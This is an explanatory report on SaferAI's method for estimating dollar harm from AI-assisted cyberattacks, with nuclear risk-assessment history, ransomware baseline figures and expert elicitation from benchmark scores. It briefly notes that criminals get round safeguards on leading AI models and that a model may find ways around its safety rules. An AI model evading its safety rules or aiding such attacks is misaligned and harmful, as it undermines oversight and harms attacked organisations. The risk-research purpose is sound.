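# SaferAI's Quantitative AI Risk Models, Built from Scenarios and Expert Judgement

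## Why SaferAI wants AI risk measured as harm, and what it takes from nuclear safety

SaferAI is a French non-profit that studies how developers and governments should manage the risks of advanced AI. In 2025 it published a method for estimating how much harm AI adds to existing dangers, and applied it to cyberattacks. The method produces a distribution of yearly damage in dollars, which shows how likely losses of each size are when attackers have AI of a given ability.

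In March 2025, SaferAI researchers ran a pilot in which cybersecurity experts used AI systems' results on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) to estimate the probability that one part of an attack would succeed. Three papers followed in December. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues for modelling AI risk and surveys how other industries model theirs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The third paper, led by Steve Barrett, presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. SaferAI calls the work a first attempt and has invited criticism.

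### Capability thresholds

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, in which they commit to testing their models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards once a model reaches a stated level, called a capability threshold. OpenAI, for example, has set one at the point where a model can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats.

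SaferAI objects that such a threshold is set on a hazard rather than on harm. A hazard is a source of risk, such as a model's skill at writing malicious code, and harm is the damage that results. The amount of harm also depends on how many criminals use the model, how well the firms they attack are defended and how much money they can extract, none of which a test score measures. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model. A company that never estimates the harm also can't tell whether its safeguards have reduced it enough.

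SaferAI also objects to wording such as "meaningful" assistance, because the developer decides what counts as meaningful and can decide differently when a strict reading would delay a product. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, notes that a qualitative assessment generally yields adjectives, calling a risk "small" or bigger than some other risk. Murray and colleagues argue that events rarely refute such adjectives. A forecast that AI will "significantly" raise cybercrime can hardly turn out wrong, but if analysts forecast a tenfold rise in damage and then see no rise, they know that they must go back to their model.

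SaferAI's earlier piece, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, found that the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all lacked a defined risk tolerance, a quantitative or even semi-quantitative assessment, and a systematic search for risks. By late 2025 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting. Touzet and colleagues welcome these but say they cannot replace risk modelling, because someone writing a safety case looks for enough evidence to support a claim of safety and does not have to trace every route to harm.

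European policy has moved partway towards SaferAI's position. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks, a category that covers cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But risk modelling, as Touzet and colleagues define it, can use qualitative ratings as well as numbers, so the Code's call for modelling does not by itself require companies to estimate harm in dollars.

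### How probabilistic risk assessment works

The technique that SaferAI wants to carry over is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Analysts list the sequences of events that lead to harm and give each a probability and a consequence. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, supplied the definition of risk behind it, a "set of triplets":

$$R = \{(S_i, L_i, X_i)\}$$

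Each triplet answers three questions. What can happen (the scenario $S_i$)? How likely is it ($L_i$)? How bad are the consequences ($X_i$)?

Nuclear safety analysts rely mainly on two kinds of diagram. To draw one of them, a fault tree, they start from a failure and work backwards to its causes, joining them with AND and OR gates. Suppose a reactor has two emergency cooling pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and each fails once in 100 demands. Cooling fails only if both pumps fail, so the gate is AND, and if the failures are independent the probability is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. Now suppose that one time in 1,000 a maintenance error has disabled both pumps together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Adding that cause through an OR gate raises the probability to about 11 in 10,000, eleven times as high.

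An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, with a branch wherever a safety system may work or fail. If a small coolant leak occurs once in 100 years of operation, the branch on which cooling then fails has a frequency of 0.01 × 0.0011, or about one core-damage accident in 90,000 years. Analysts who had assumed independent pumps would have reported one in a million. (The figures are invented, but the size of the error is not unusual, as the history below bears out.)

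Real assessments cover thousands of such sequences. Nuclear analysts follow them through three levels: damage to the core, release of radioactive material from the containment building, and effects on people and land outside. The failure rates come from operating records and component tests where these exist. Where they don't, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates, with their uncertainty, from specialists. Touzet and colleagues recommend formal protocols and calibration training because experts tend to overrate the kinds of failure that have recently been in the news.

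### The Reactor Safety Study

American regulators adopted PRA slowly, after several embarrassments. Wellock (2021), the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts this history in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1957 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, sponsored a study which found that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and destroy property worth 7 billion dollars. To estimate the probability, the commission polled experts and settled on about one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody knew. According to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, some experts had refused to give a figure because doing so would suggest that one could exist. Two more estimates in the 1960s did not settle the question. One put the risk of a major accident at no more than one in 500 years of operation, while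 the other implied, even at its pessimistic end, that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had a single accident.

Until 1966, nuclear regulators could argue that even the worst accident would release no radioactive material, because the containment building would hold. That year, experts recognised that a molten core in the new, larger reactors might breach it. Regulators then had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very unlikely, and for that they needed probabilities. AI developers face a similar change. One template for an AI safety case rests on inability, the claim that a model cannot give an attacker serious help. Once a model can, its developer has to argue about how likely harm is.

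The Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, in 1972. He and nearly 60 experts combined fault trees and event trees in one analysis, and the newly created NRC published the final report, WASH-1400, in October 1975. Rasmussen's team had expected to confirm the familiar figure of one in a million but arrived at about one in 17,000. Most of the risk came from small coolant leaks, human error and common-cause failures rather than from the large pipe ruptures that engineers had designed their safety systems to handle.

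The study's executive summary, which one commissioner had shaped with public relations in mind, compared these very uncertain probabilities with well-measured ones such as the risk of air crashes. After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the fault-tree and event-tree approach but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It judged their error bounds "greatly understated" because the data were often inadequate, the analysts had been unable to quantify common-cause failures, and some of the statistics were questionable.

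Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent Congress the commission's response on 18 January 1979. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of PRA in regulation. Staff could use PRA to compare accident sequences or designs that were similar enough, but were not to estimate absolute failure probabilities for subsystems without adequate data. That rule is awkward for SaferAI because records of harm from AI-assisted attacks are still scarce. It would leave some room for comparisons, such as finding the step at which attackers most often fail, but little for estimating total harm in dollars.

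Ten weeks after the statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open, coolant drained away, and operators misled by their instruments made the problem worse. WASH-1400 had ranked this kind of accident, a small leak compounded by human error, above large ruptures. But Rasmussen's team had studied a different reactor design and, as Bartel points out, had not identified the sequence that occurred, in which operators switched off pumps they needed. One accident could confirm the team's ranking of causes, but it could not confirm their estimated frequency of one in 17,000.

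In 1986, acting on recommendations from the presidential commission on the accident, the NRC adopted safety goals. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and the NRC set quantitative objectives for judging whether plants complied. SaferAI cites a related benchmark of less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. The goals were a statement of policy, not a regulation (Travers, 2001, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*). The NRC did not endorse PRA for all regulatory matters until 1995, twenty years after WASH-1400, and then only as far as methods and data allowed and as a complement to its older rules.

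### The case for imperfect numbers

SaferAI concludes from this history that a flawed estimate can be worth publishing. To produce a number, analysts have to write down their assumptions about attackers, targets and defences, so critics can challenge a particular assumption instead of a general impression. Numbers also show where people disagree and by how much. Wellock describes a dispute over how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed. The manufacturer, General Electric, claimed odds of less than one in 400 trillion, while the regulator's staff thought one in 1,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". The numbers did not settle the dispute, which went on for another 15 years, or stop an interested party from choosing a convenient figure. But they made clear how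 far apart the two sides were, which might have been hidden if both had merely called the failure "unlikely".

The third benefit is that a regulator can set a limit on harm. Murray and colleagues cite American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A corresponding claim for AI would be that if a model scores above a certain level on a given benchmark, we are 90% confident that expected yearly damage will exceed a billion dollars. A regulator could compare that estimate with a tolerance set in advance, but it may not be possible to check the estimate itself. According to Wellock, the first informal numerical goals for reactors were unverifiable because confirming them would have taken generations of operating experience.

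Touzet and colleagues do not claim that quantitative estimates are more accurate than qualitative ones, and they warn that people give undue weight to figures that look precise. Murray and colleagues, however, believe that carrying confidence intervals through the calculation by simulation lets them make overall claims with high confidence. The Lewis review is a reason to doubt this. Confidence intervals cover only the uncertainty that analysts have thought to include, and the reviewers found that the error bounds Rasmussen's team had calculated were far too narrow.

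### Where the comparison with reactors strains

A reactor analyst can look up how often a valve sticks. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can break a modern AI system into components with known failure rates. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. SaferAI's method avoids part of this difficulty because its analysts break down the attack instead of the AI. A criminal has to get into a network before encrypting its files, whatever software he uses, and analysts can ask how often each step succeeds. This works for misuse. Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover loss of control as well, but it is much less clear what the steps would be if an AI system itself were the source of the harm.

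Attackers are the larger problem because, unlike a pump in a nuclear plant, they study defences and learn from failure. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goal. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to get into a system. The attacker learns from the first 100 failures before making the 101st attempt, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent and identical will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach. The insurance industry may be a closer precedent for SaferAI's cyber models. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a framework that expresses cyber risk as expected loss in money, splits the risk into factors and combines them by simulation. Users of FAIR often assume that the factors are independent and that extreme losses are rare, and Touzet and colleagues warn that both assumptions can hide the worst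 outcomes.

Wisakanto and colleagues respond differently to the shortage of data. They keep PRA but replace point probabilities with broad bands, typically an order of magnitude wide, in which assessors place each scenario's likelihood and severity. The severity scale runs from marginal harm to global catastrophe. To find the likelihood, an assessor multiplies three terms: the probability that the capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it does, and the probability that harm follows from the misuse. Murray and colleagues, by contrast, estimate every step of the attack separately and express uncertainty as a range around each estimate. Bands make false precision harder, which helps when the evidence is an expert's guess. But they can miss increases of the size SaferAI is trying to measure. If AI doubled the yearly damage from ransomware, for example, the estimate might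 well stay in the same band.

Touzet and colleagues examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic assessment with deterministic rules, which a system must meet however unlikely the failure. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. Banks must show that they would survive a prescribed hypothetical recession. The US Navy's submarine safety programme goes furthest. It refuses to certify a submarine based on a probabilistic risk assessment, because nobody can verify one, and requires observations, measurements or tests instead. Elsewhere in submarine engineering, analysts have used probabilistic methods for technology without a track record, such as lithium-ion batteries.

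Touzet and colleagues want the same mixture of estimates and hard requirements for AI, and say that for some harms the probability "must" be zero. No industry in their survey achieves that (aviation's limit is one in a billion flight hours), but they are still right that some dangers call for a hard requirement as well as an estimate. They concede that developers cannot yet meet such a requirement, because nobody can list all the accidents a general-purpose system might cause, a model may find ways around its safety rules, and no one can safely stage a real loss of control as a test. They therefore call for research into AI systems that can be proven safe. Until that research succeeds, a regulator who adopted SaferAI's estimates would have to rely on them more than the NRC ever relied on WASH-1400, since every American reactor also had to pass fixed engineering tests.

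## How a scenario becomes a calculated risk

### Choosing which attacks to model

SaferAI's analysts cannot model every possible cyberattack, so they divide the field into risk scenarios, each of which combines an actor, a target and a method. They explain their choices for cybercrime in Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. (This is the third December paper, which SaferAI also cites with Barrett's name first.)

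SaferAI classifies actors on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from OC1, an amateur's effort, to OC5, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. It takes targets from American and British government lists of critical infrastructure. For methods, it started with seven attack types, including phishing and malware, from *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a 2025 Google DeepMind study by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations, the product of five actor levels, 16 American infrastructure sectors and seven attack types.

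The analysts then narrowed the combinations to nine scenarios. They removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and dropped near-duplicates. They favoured attacks with a long record and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably. They also worked with cybersecurity experts to turn attack types into complete attacks, since phishing, for example, only gets an attacker into a system.

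| | Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1: an amateur with up to $1,000 | Small and medium firms, regional banks | Phishing, then changing the payment details on a genuine invoice |
| 2 | OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Data-rich organisations such as clinics and law firms | Buying stolen passwords, taking data and threatening to publish it |
| 3 | OC2 | Small and medium firms | Phishing with password-stealing malware, then selling the access |
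| 4 | OC3: about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Flooding a service with traffic, sometimes for ransom |
| 5 | OC3 | Small businesses | Ransomware, entering through a flaw in a public-facing application |
| 6 | OC3 | Large companies | The same |
| 7 | OC4: a leading cyber-capable institution | A regional electricity utility | Moving from office computers into control systems to cause a blackout |
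| 8 | OC4 | A utility serving several states | The same |
| 9 | OC5: a leading state's top cyber unit | A large weapons and aerospace contractor | Espionage with malware that changes its own code |

The analysts paired scenario 5 with 6 and scenario 7 with 8 to see whether AI lets the same kind of attacker take on bigger, better-defended victims.

Because the analysts kept only scenarios where they expected uplift, finding uplift in most of the nine would not show that AI helps with cybercrime in general. The selection also favours familiar attacks. Experts told SaferAI that AI might lead to quite new attacks, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI worm. SaferAI replies that its models project only 12 months ahead, and that novel attacks will probably make up a small part of the risk in that time.

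### From four factors to attack steps

Each model multiplies four risk factors:

$$\text{yearly risk} = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

The analysts estimate actors and attempts separately because AI could draw in new criminals, speed up existing ones, or both.

The probability of success is the most complicated factor, so the analysts split it into attack steps. They take these from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' goals and methods compiled from real incidents. It lists 14 objectives, called tactics, such as initial access (getting into a network), privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) and exfiltration (sending stolen data out). A tactic becomes a step in the model only if failing at it would ruin the whole attack. The analysts often set the probability of success at 100% for reconnaissance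 and gathering tools, because a criminal who fails at those never launches an attack, and the number of attempts already reflects that.

The probability of success is then a product in which each step is conditional on the one before:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times \dots \times P(s_n \mid s_{n-1})$$

Here $s_i$ means success at step $i$, and the vertical bar means "given". An expert asked about lateral movement (spreading to other machines) therefore considers only attackers who have already gained administrator rights. Strictly, the probability of each step should be conditional on success at all the earlier ones. Conditioning only on the step immediately before gives the same answer if nobody can complete a step without completing all the earlier ones. That is roughly true of a break-in, but attackers repeat some tactics and change their order.

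Some steps have several possible methods, which ATT&CK calls techniques. The analysts combine a step's techniques with one of three gates. For example, one technique might work 60% of the time and another 50%, independently of each other.

- If the attacker needs both, the gate is AND, and the step succeeds 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time.
- If either is enough and the attacker can try both, the gate is OR, and the figure is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 80%.
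- If either is enough but the attacker can try only one, the gate is CHOICE, and the figure is at most 60%. A thief might smuggle data out through disguised network traffic or through an insider with a USB stick, for example, but trying one could expose him before he tried the other.

Engineers usually add a small "leak" probability to such gates to cover routes nobody has listed. SaferAI sets it to zero for simplicity, so the model's probability of success is slightly too low.

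The analysts could split steps almost indefinitely. Finer steps are easier to match to a particular AI ability and make it easier to see where attackers get stuck. But an expert who estimates named techniques one by one will miss routes that an overall judgement would include. Two experts may also picture different routes, so that their combined figures describe no real attack. The analysts therefore stop splitting once an expert can estimate the step and the model covers each way in which AI might help with it. They leave a step whole if records show how often it succeeds but not how, if it nearly always succeeds, or if the attackers' methods are too obscure to list, as with state hackers. They decided against attack trees, which map every route through one specific network, because one network cannot represent thousands of different ones and experts would have to supply far too many estimates.

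### An invented example

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year at some attack. It has five steps, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.02. Each success does $500,000 of damage. The baseline risk is

$$100 \times 10 \times 0.02 \times \$500{,}000 = \$10 \text{ million a year.}$$

Now the groups get AI. Their number rises to 150, each makes 12 attempts, and one step becomes twice as likely to succeed, going from 0.4 to 0.8. The probability of success doubles to 0.04, and the risk is

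$$150 \times 12 \times 0.04 \times \$500{,}000 = \$36 \text{ million a year.}$$

How much of the increase comes from each factor? In dollars, the answer depends on the order in which we change them. If the probability of success doubles first, it adds $10 million. If it doubles last, after the attacks have become more numerous, it adds $18 million. SaferAI uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every possible order. The analysts apply it to the logarithm of the risk, where multiplication becomes addition and the order stops mattering. Each factor's Shapley value is then simply the logarithm of its own increase:

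| Factor | Increase | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 2.0 times | 0.693 | 54% |
| Actors | 1.5 times | 0.405 | 32% |
| Attempts per actor | 1.2 times | 0.182 | 14% |
| Damage per success | unchanged | 0 | 0% |

These are shares of a 3.6-fold increase, not of the extra $26 million. In the real models, a factor can also fall when attackers use AI, which gives it a negative share.

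### A real baseline

SaferAI publishes one baseline in full, for scenario 5. The attackers are gangs of about ten people who rent ransomware from a larger criminal operator. They break into businesses with 75 to 250 employees, steal data, encrypt files and demand money for both. The analysts estimated these values, with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile:

| Risk factor or attack step | Most likely | Range |
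|---|---|---|
| Actors (gangs) | 10 | 1–40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75–500 |
| Initial access | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery (finding valuable systems) | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection (gathering data) | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% |
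| Impact (encrypting files) | 80% | 60–90% |
| Ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000–400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $0.3–1.5 million |

The probabilities of the steps multiply to a 6.4% chance of success, and the damage comes to about $0.8 million, so the baseline risk is about $102 million a year. An attack counts as a success if the gang completes it, whether or not the victim pays. The analysts assume that 30% of victims pay, with a mean payment of $550,000, and include this in the ransom figure.

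The baseline figures come from security companies, police and government agencies, consultancies and the trade press. Most of the data cover the two or three years before the study, when the analysts think AI gave attackers little help. If they are wrong, the baseline already includes some uplift from AI, and the models will understate the total.

Some of the inputs are guesses. To estimate the number of gangs, the analysts assumed that the three largest ransomware operators have 150 affiliates each and five others have 50 each, for a total of 700. They took about 200 of these affiliates to be ten-person gangs, and 40% of those gangs, or 80, to attack businesses of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the remaining 32 get in through software flaws, which leaves about ten gangs.

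The number of attempts is harder to estimate, because criminals and victims rarely report failed attacks. The analysts estimated about 150 attempts a year from the time a gang has available, 350 from reports of successful attacks, and 400 by assuming that a gang needs roughly one paid ransom a month to keep going. They settled on 200. Both of the higher figures assume that about one attempt in ten succeeds, so the estimates of attempts and success rate are not independent. The records are better evidence for the number of successful attacks than for either factor alone, but the model does not match the figure of about 35 per gang per year behind the 350 estimate, since 200 attempts at a 6.4% success rate give only 13.

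As a check, the analysts scaled up the gangs' ransom income to cover all such criminals. They got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million in ransoms that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. This gives some support to the ransom estimate, but it doesn't test the estimate of recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the damage in the model.

An outside expert reviews each baseline, and the analysts usually accept the suggested changes. To test whether reviewers would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues altered three of the 12 probabilities in a ransomware model and rewrote the reasoning to match. They raised execution from 50% to 85% and privilege escalation from 70% to 90%, and cut collection from 90% to 25%. The reviewer objected to all three. He called the first "probably a little high" and suggested 60%, said the second also felt a little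 high, and did not expect collection to be a significant obstacle.

SaferAI concludes that the review works as planned, but its evidence is weak because it tested only one person, who knew that some values might be false. The published log covers only the altered values, so it does not show whether he also objected to genuine ones. His answer on execution may also show anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. He proposed a figure above the original 50% after being shown 85%. In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing a finished model carries this risk. The alternative is to have several experts build models separately and then agree on one, which costs more.

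### From estimates to a distribution

SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, because multiplying the most likely values would give a single figure and ignore the ranges. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to those that depend on it. Here they run from the AI's benchmark results, which serve as key risk indicators, to the attack steps and the other risk factors. Experts estimate what value each factor would take if attackers had AI of a given ability, and say how sure they are.

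The analysts then fit a curve to each expert's best guess and range. For probabilities they use the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean either way. For quantities such as the number of gangs they use a relative of it called PERT, which has a minimum $a$, a most likely value $m$, a maximum $b$ and a mean of

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

If an expert estimates a minimum of 1 gang, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40, the mean is 13.5. The mean is above ten because the expert would not be surprised by many more gangs. This is one reason the simulated risk can differ from the $102 million that simple multiplication gives.

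The last stage is Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times and collects the results. Each run uses only one expert because someone who expects AI to help attackers at one step often expects the same at others. Mixing experts within a run would cancel out much of their disagreement and make the result look too certain.

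The resulting distribution shows uncertainty about *expected* yearly harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. In the invented example, 1,000 baseline attempts with a 2% chance of success produce an average of 20 successful attacks a year. Even if everyone knew the factors exactly, luck might make it 15 one year and 25 the next, but the simulation would return $10 million every time. So if the 95th percentile is $50 million, the model gives a 5% probability that the *average* exceeds $50 million. It does not mean that one year in 20 will be that bad. Murray and colleagues present the method as a way to state the probability that annual damages will exceed some amount, but this simulation can't provide that. They could add a second layer of random draws for luck, but left it out to keep the first version simple.

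### What the models simplify

The models treat the number of actors and the probability of success as independent, although an easier crime should attract more criminals. SaferAI cites computational reasons for this. Experts can allow for the effect when they estimate how many actors would use a given AI, but the simulation still draws the two factors separately. Suppose an expert gives even odds to there being 100 or 200 gangs, and even odds to 2% or 4% of attacks succeeding. The worst combination, 200 gangs and a 4% success rate, has a probability of one in four if the factors are independent and one in two if they always rise together, which makes expected harm 11% higher.

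The models also assume that defences stay fixed while attackers improve, because SaferAI thinks attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may well be true for a year, but SaferAI also estimates the risk from a future AI that can complete every benchmark task, and defenders would probably have that AI too.

In the model, each attack step either succeeds or fails, and if any step fails, there is no damage. This reduces the number of estimates experts must supply. But a gang that steals data and then fails to encrypt anything can still demand a ransom, and some gangs now prefer to skip encryption. The ransomware group Cl0p, once known for doing both, increasingly just steals data.

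The treatment of extreme losses is more worrying. Experts estimate the average damage per attack, and SaferAI admits that experts find it hard to account for rare catastrophes in that average. The PERT curve then rules out any average above its maximum. SaferAI likes bounded curves because they exclude impossible values, but nobody knows how much damage is possible. Murray and colleagues accept that they probably underestimate total damage when a few huge attacks cause much of it, and they recommend modelling such attacks separately.

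Finally, the risk models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. SaferAI points to reports that criminals can still get round the safeguards on leading AI models, and other AI models can be downloaded and modified. The analysts could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets access, and they expect to need this step as safeguards improve. Until they add it, a developer cannot use the risk models to find out how much its safeguards reduce harm, which was one of SaferAI's main reasons for measuring harm.

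### Google DeepMind's alternative: cost

Rodriguez and colleagues avoid many of these estimates by measuring how much cheaper AI makes an attack. They argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of complex attacks, which have so far required time and skill that few criminals have. They studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven typical attack chains, much as economists choose a basket of goods to track inflation. They then used incident records and experts' judgements of relative cost to look for bottlenecks, the phases that cost attackers most. They propose measuring how much an AI reduces the time, skill or effort each bottleneck requires, and combining the results into a "cost differential score".

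SaferAI prefers probabilities because they apply to any kind of risk, whereas analysts who measure cost have to convert time, money and knowledge into a common unit. It concedes that cost may give a simpler idea of uplift. If AI cuts the work behind an attack from ten days to one without making it more likely to succeed, a cost measure reflects the change directly, while SaferAI's model reflects it only if experts raise their estimates of the number of actors or attempts. But a cost score doesn't measure how many people will attack or how much damage they will do, so a regulator with a limit on yearly harm could not use it to determine whether an AI system exceeded that limit.

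## How experts turn benchmark results into estimates of AI uplift

To estimate uplift from a baseline, SaferAI needs to know how each risk factor changes when criminals have an AI of a given ability. No records show this directly, so it uses benchmark results as key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of what an AI can do, and asks cybersecurity experts what a given result implies for each factor.

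Benchmarks suit this purpose because researchers can run the same test on every new AI. Once experts have estimated the risk factors for several levels of performance, analysts can enter a new AI's score and get a new risk estimate without consulting the experts again. Incident reports could also serve as indicators, but they cover only AI that criminals already use.

### Choosing and ranking the tasks

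Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. They wanted benchmarks with some tasks that AI systems of the time could not complete, so that the risk models would also cover future abilities. They also wanted benchmarks that other researchers trusted, with realistic tasks, fixed scoring and a clear order of difficulty. They rejected most candidates for using multiple-choice questions or having another AI grade the answers.

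Cybench consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text. It rates each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards, and an AI has to detect, exploit or patch them. The analysts generally use Cybench for risk factors that involve cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench for those that depend on exploiting software in everyday use.

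Because the tasks are ordered by difficulty, a single task can represent a whole level of ability. Experts estimate what value a factor would have if a given task were the hardest one an AI could complete. They should assume that the AI can also complete every easier task.

BountyBench has no equivalent of Cybench's fastest-team times, and the size of the reward was a poor guide to difficulty, so the analysts had a language model rank the tasks in four ways: by scoring each task's difficulty, by estimating how long a human would need, by repeatedly removing the easiest remaining task, and by doing the same with the hardest. They combined the four rankings by giving each task points based on its position in each, and had a cybersecurity expert rank some of the tasks as a check. Cybench's human times are also only a rough measure of difficulty, since a task can take hours because it is tedious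 rather than difficult.

### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI collects the estimates with the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see one another's reasoning in between. Each expert first studies the material and makes an estimate alone. The group then discusses the answers with a moderator to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but the experts don't have to agree. Everyone then estimates again privately, and the analysts combine the final answers mathematically.

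For each estimate, an expert gives four numbers: a best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. For a step that succeeds 50% of the time at baseline, an expert might give a best guess of 65% and a range of 50% to 85%, with 80% confidence. The protocol's developers let experts choose their own range and then rate their confidence in it because they believe this reduces the usual errors people make in judging their own confidence.

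### The pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tried the procedure on a single attack step. In the scenario, a criminal group uses targeted phishing to get into a large American company in the S&P 500 index. The experts estimated the probability that the group would then succeed in creating and deploying malware with an AI's help, assuming that "this specific task is the hardest task that the LLM can solve". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They knew the baseline of 25%, which professional forecasters had estimated in a separate study.

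The two-hour workshop covered five Cybench tasks. The fastest human teams' times on these tasks ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read it and make an estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. They worked in two groups, A and B, because groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion.

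Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating, so the results for the harder tasks come from five people. One workshop participant also co-wrote the paper.

The experts estimated that the best AI systems of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the probability of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For an AI that could solve all of Cybench, they estimated 40% to 65%. The second range is wide largely because the groups disagreed. Group A reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited technical skill, so an AI that could solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few people know how to use an AI well for such work.

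On the easiest task, the two groups' final averages were nearly the same, at 28% and 27%. On the fourth task, which involves escaping from a restricted Python environment, group A averaged 52% before the discussion and group B averaged 34%. The discussion widened the gap from 18 points to 25, with final averages of 58% and 33%. The mean of all five final answers for this task is 48%, which falls between the two groups' averages and doesn't represent any expert's view.

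Discussion corrected some apparent mistakes. One expert started at 75% on the easiest task and came down to 30%. But the experts still made different assumptions about how well the company was defended, how much time the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once. Some felt a pull to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. One gave a lower probability for the third task than for the second because he found the third more tedious than creative. But an AI that can do the third task should also be able to do the second, so he seems to have judged how useful the task was instead of what the AI could do.

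Murray and colleagues concluded that writing more competition tasks would not settle the disagreement. They recommended uplift studies, experiments that compare how well people perform with and without AI, because such studies leave less for experts to infer.

### Nine experts and one ransomware scenario

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the full study, and nine took part. They estimated the uplift in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. There were ten risk factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert had to make 50 estimates a round, totalling 200 numbers, and explain them. The experts worked in their own time and met online between the two rounds for a discussion led by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The study took about eight weeks and cost about $10,000, which is why SaferAI used LLM estimators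 (language models prompted to play cybersecurity experts) for the other scenarios.

To limit the work, the analysts did not ask the experts about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. AI can't raise the success rate of any one of these steps by much, but the baseline for this scenario contains four of them. If AI made all four certain to succeed, attacks would succeed 1.7 times as often, an increase the experts had no opportunity to estimate.

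The experts' answers varied far more for quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than for probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a step succeeds half the time at baseline, an expert can at most double that rate, but he can multiply the number of gangs by ten. Only the disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. Because the model multiplies all the factors together, its estimate of total damage depends heavily on the numbers experts disagree about most.

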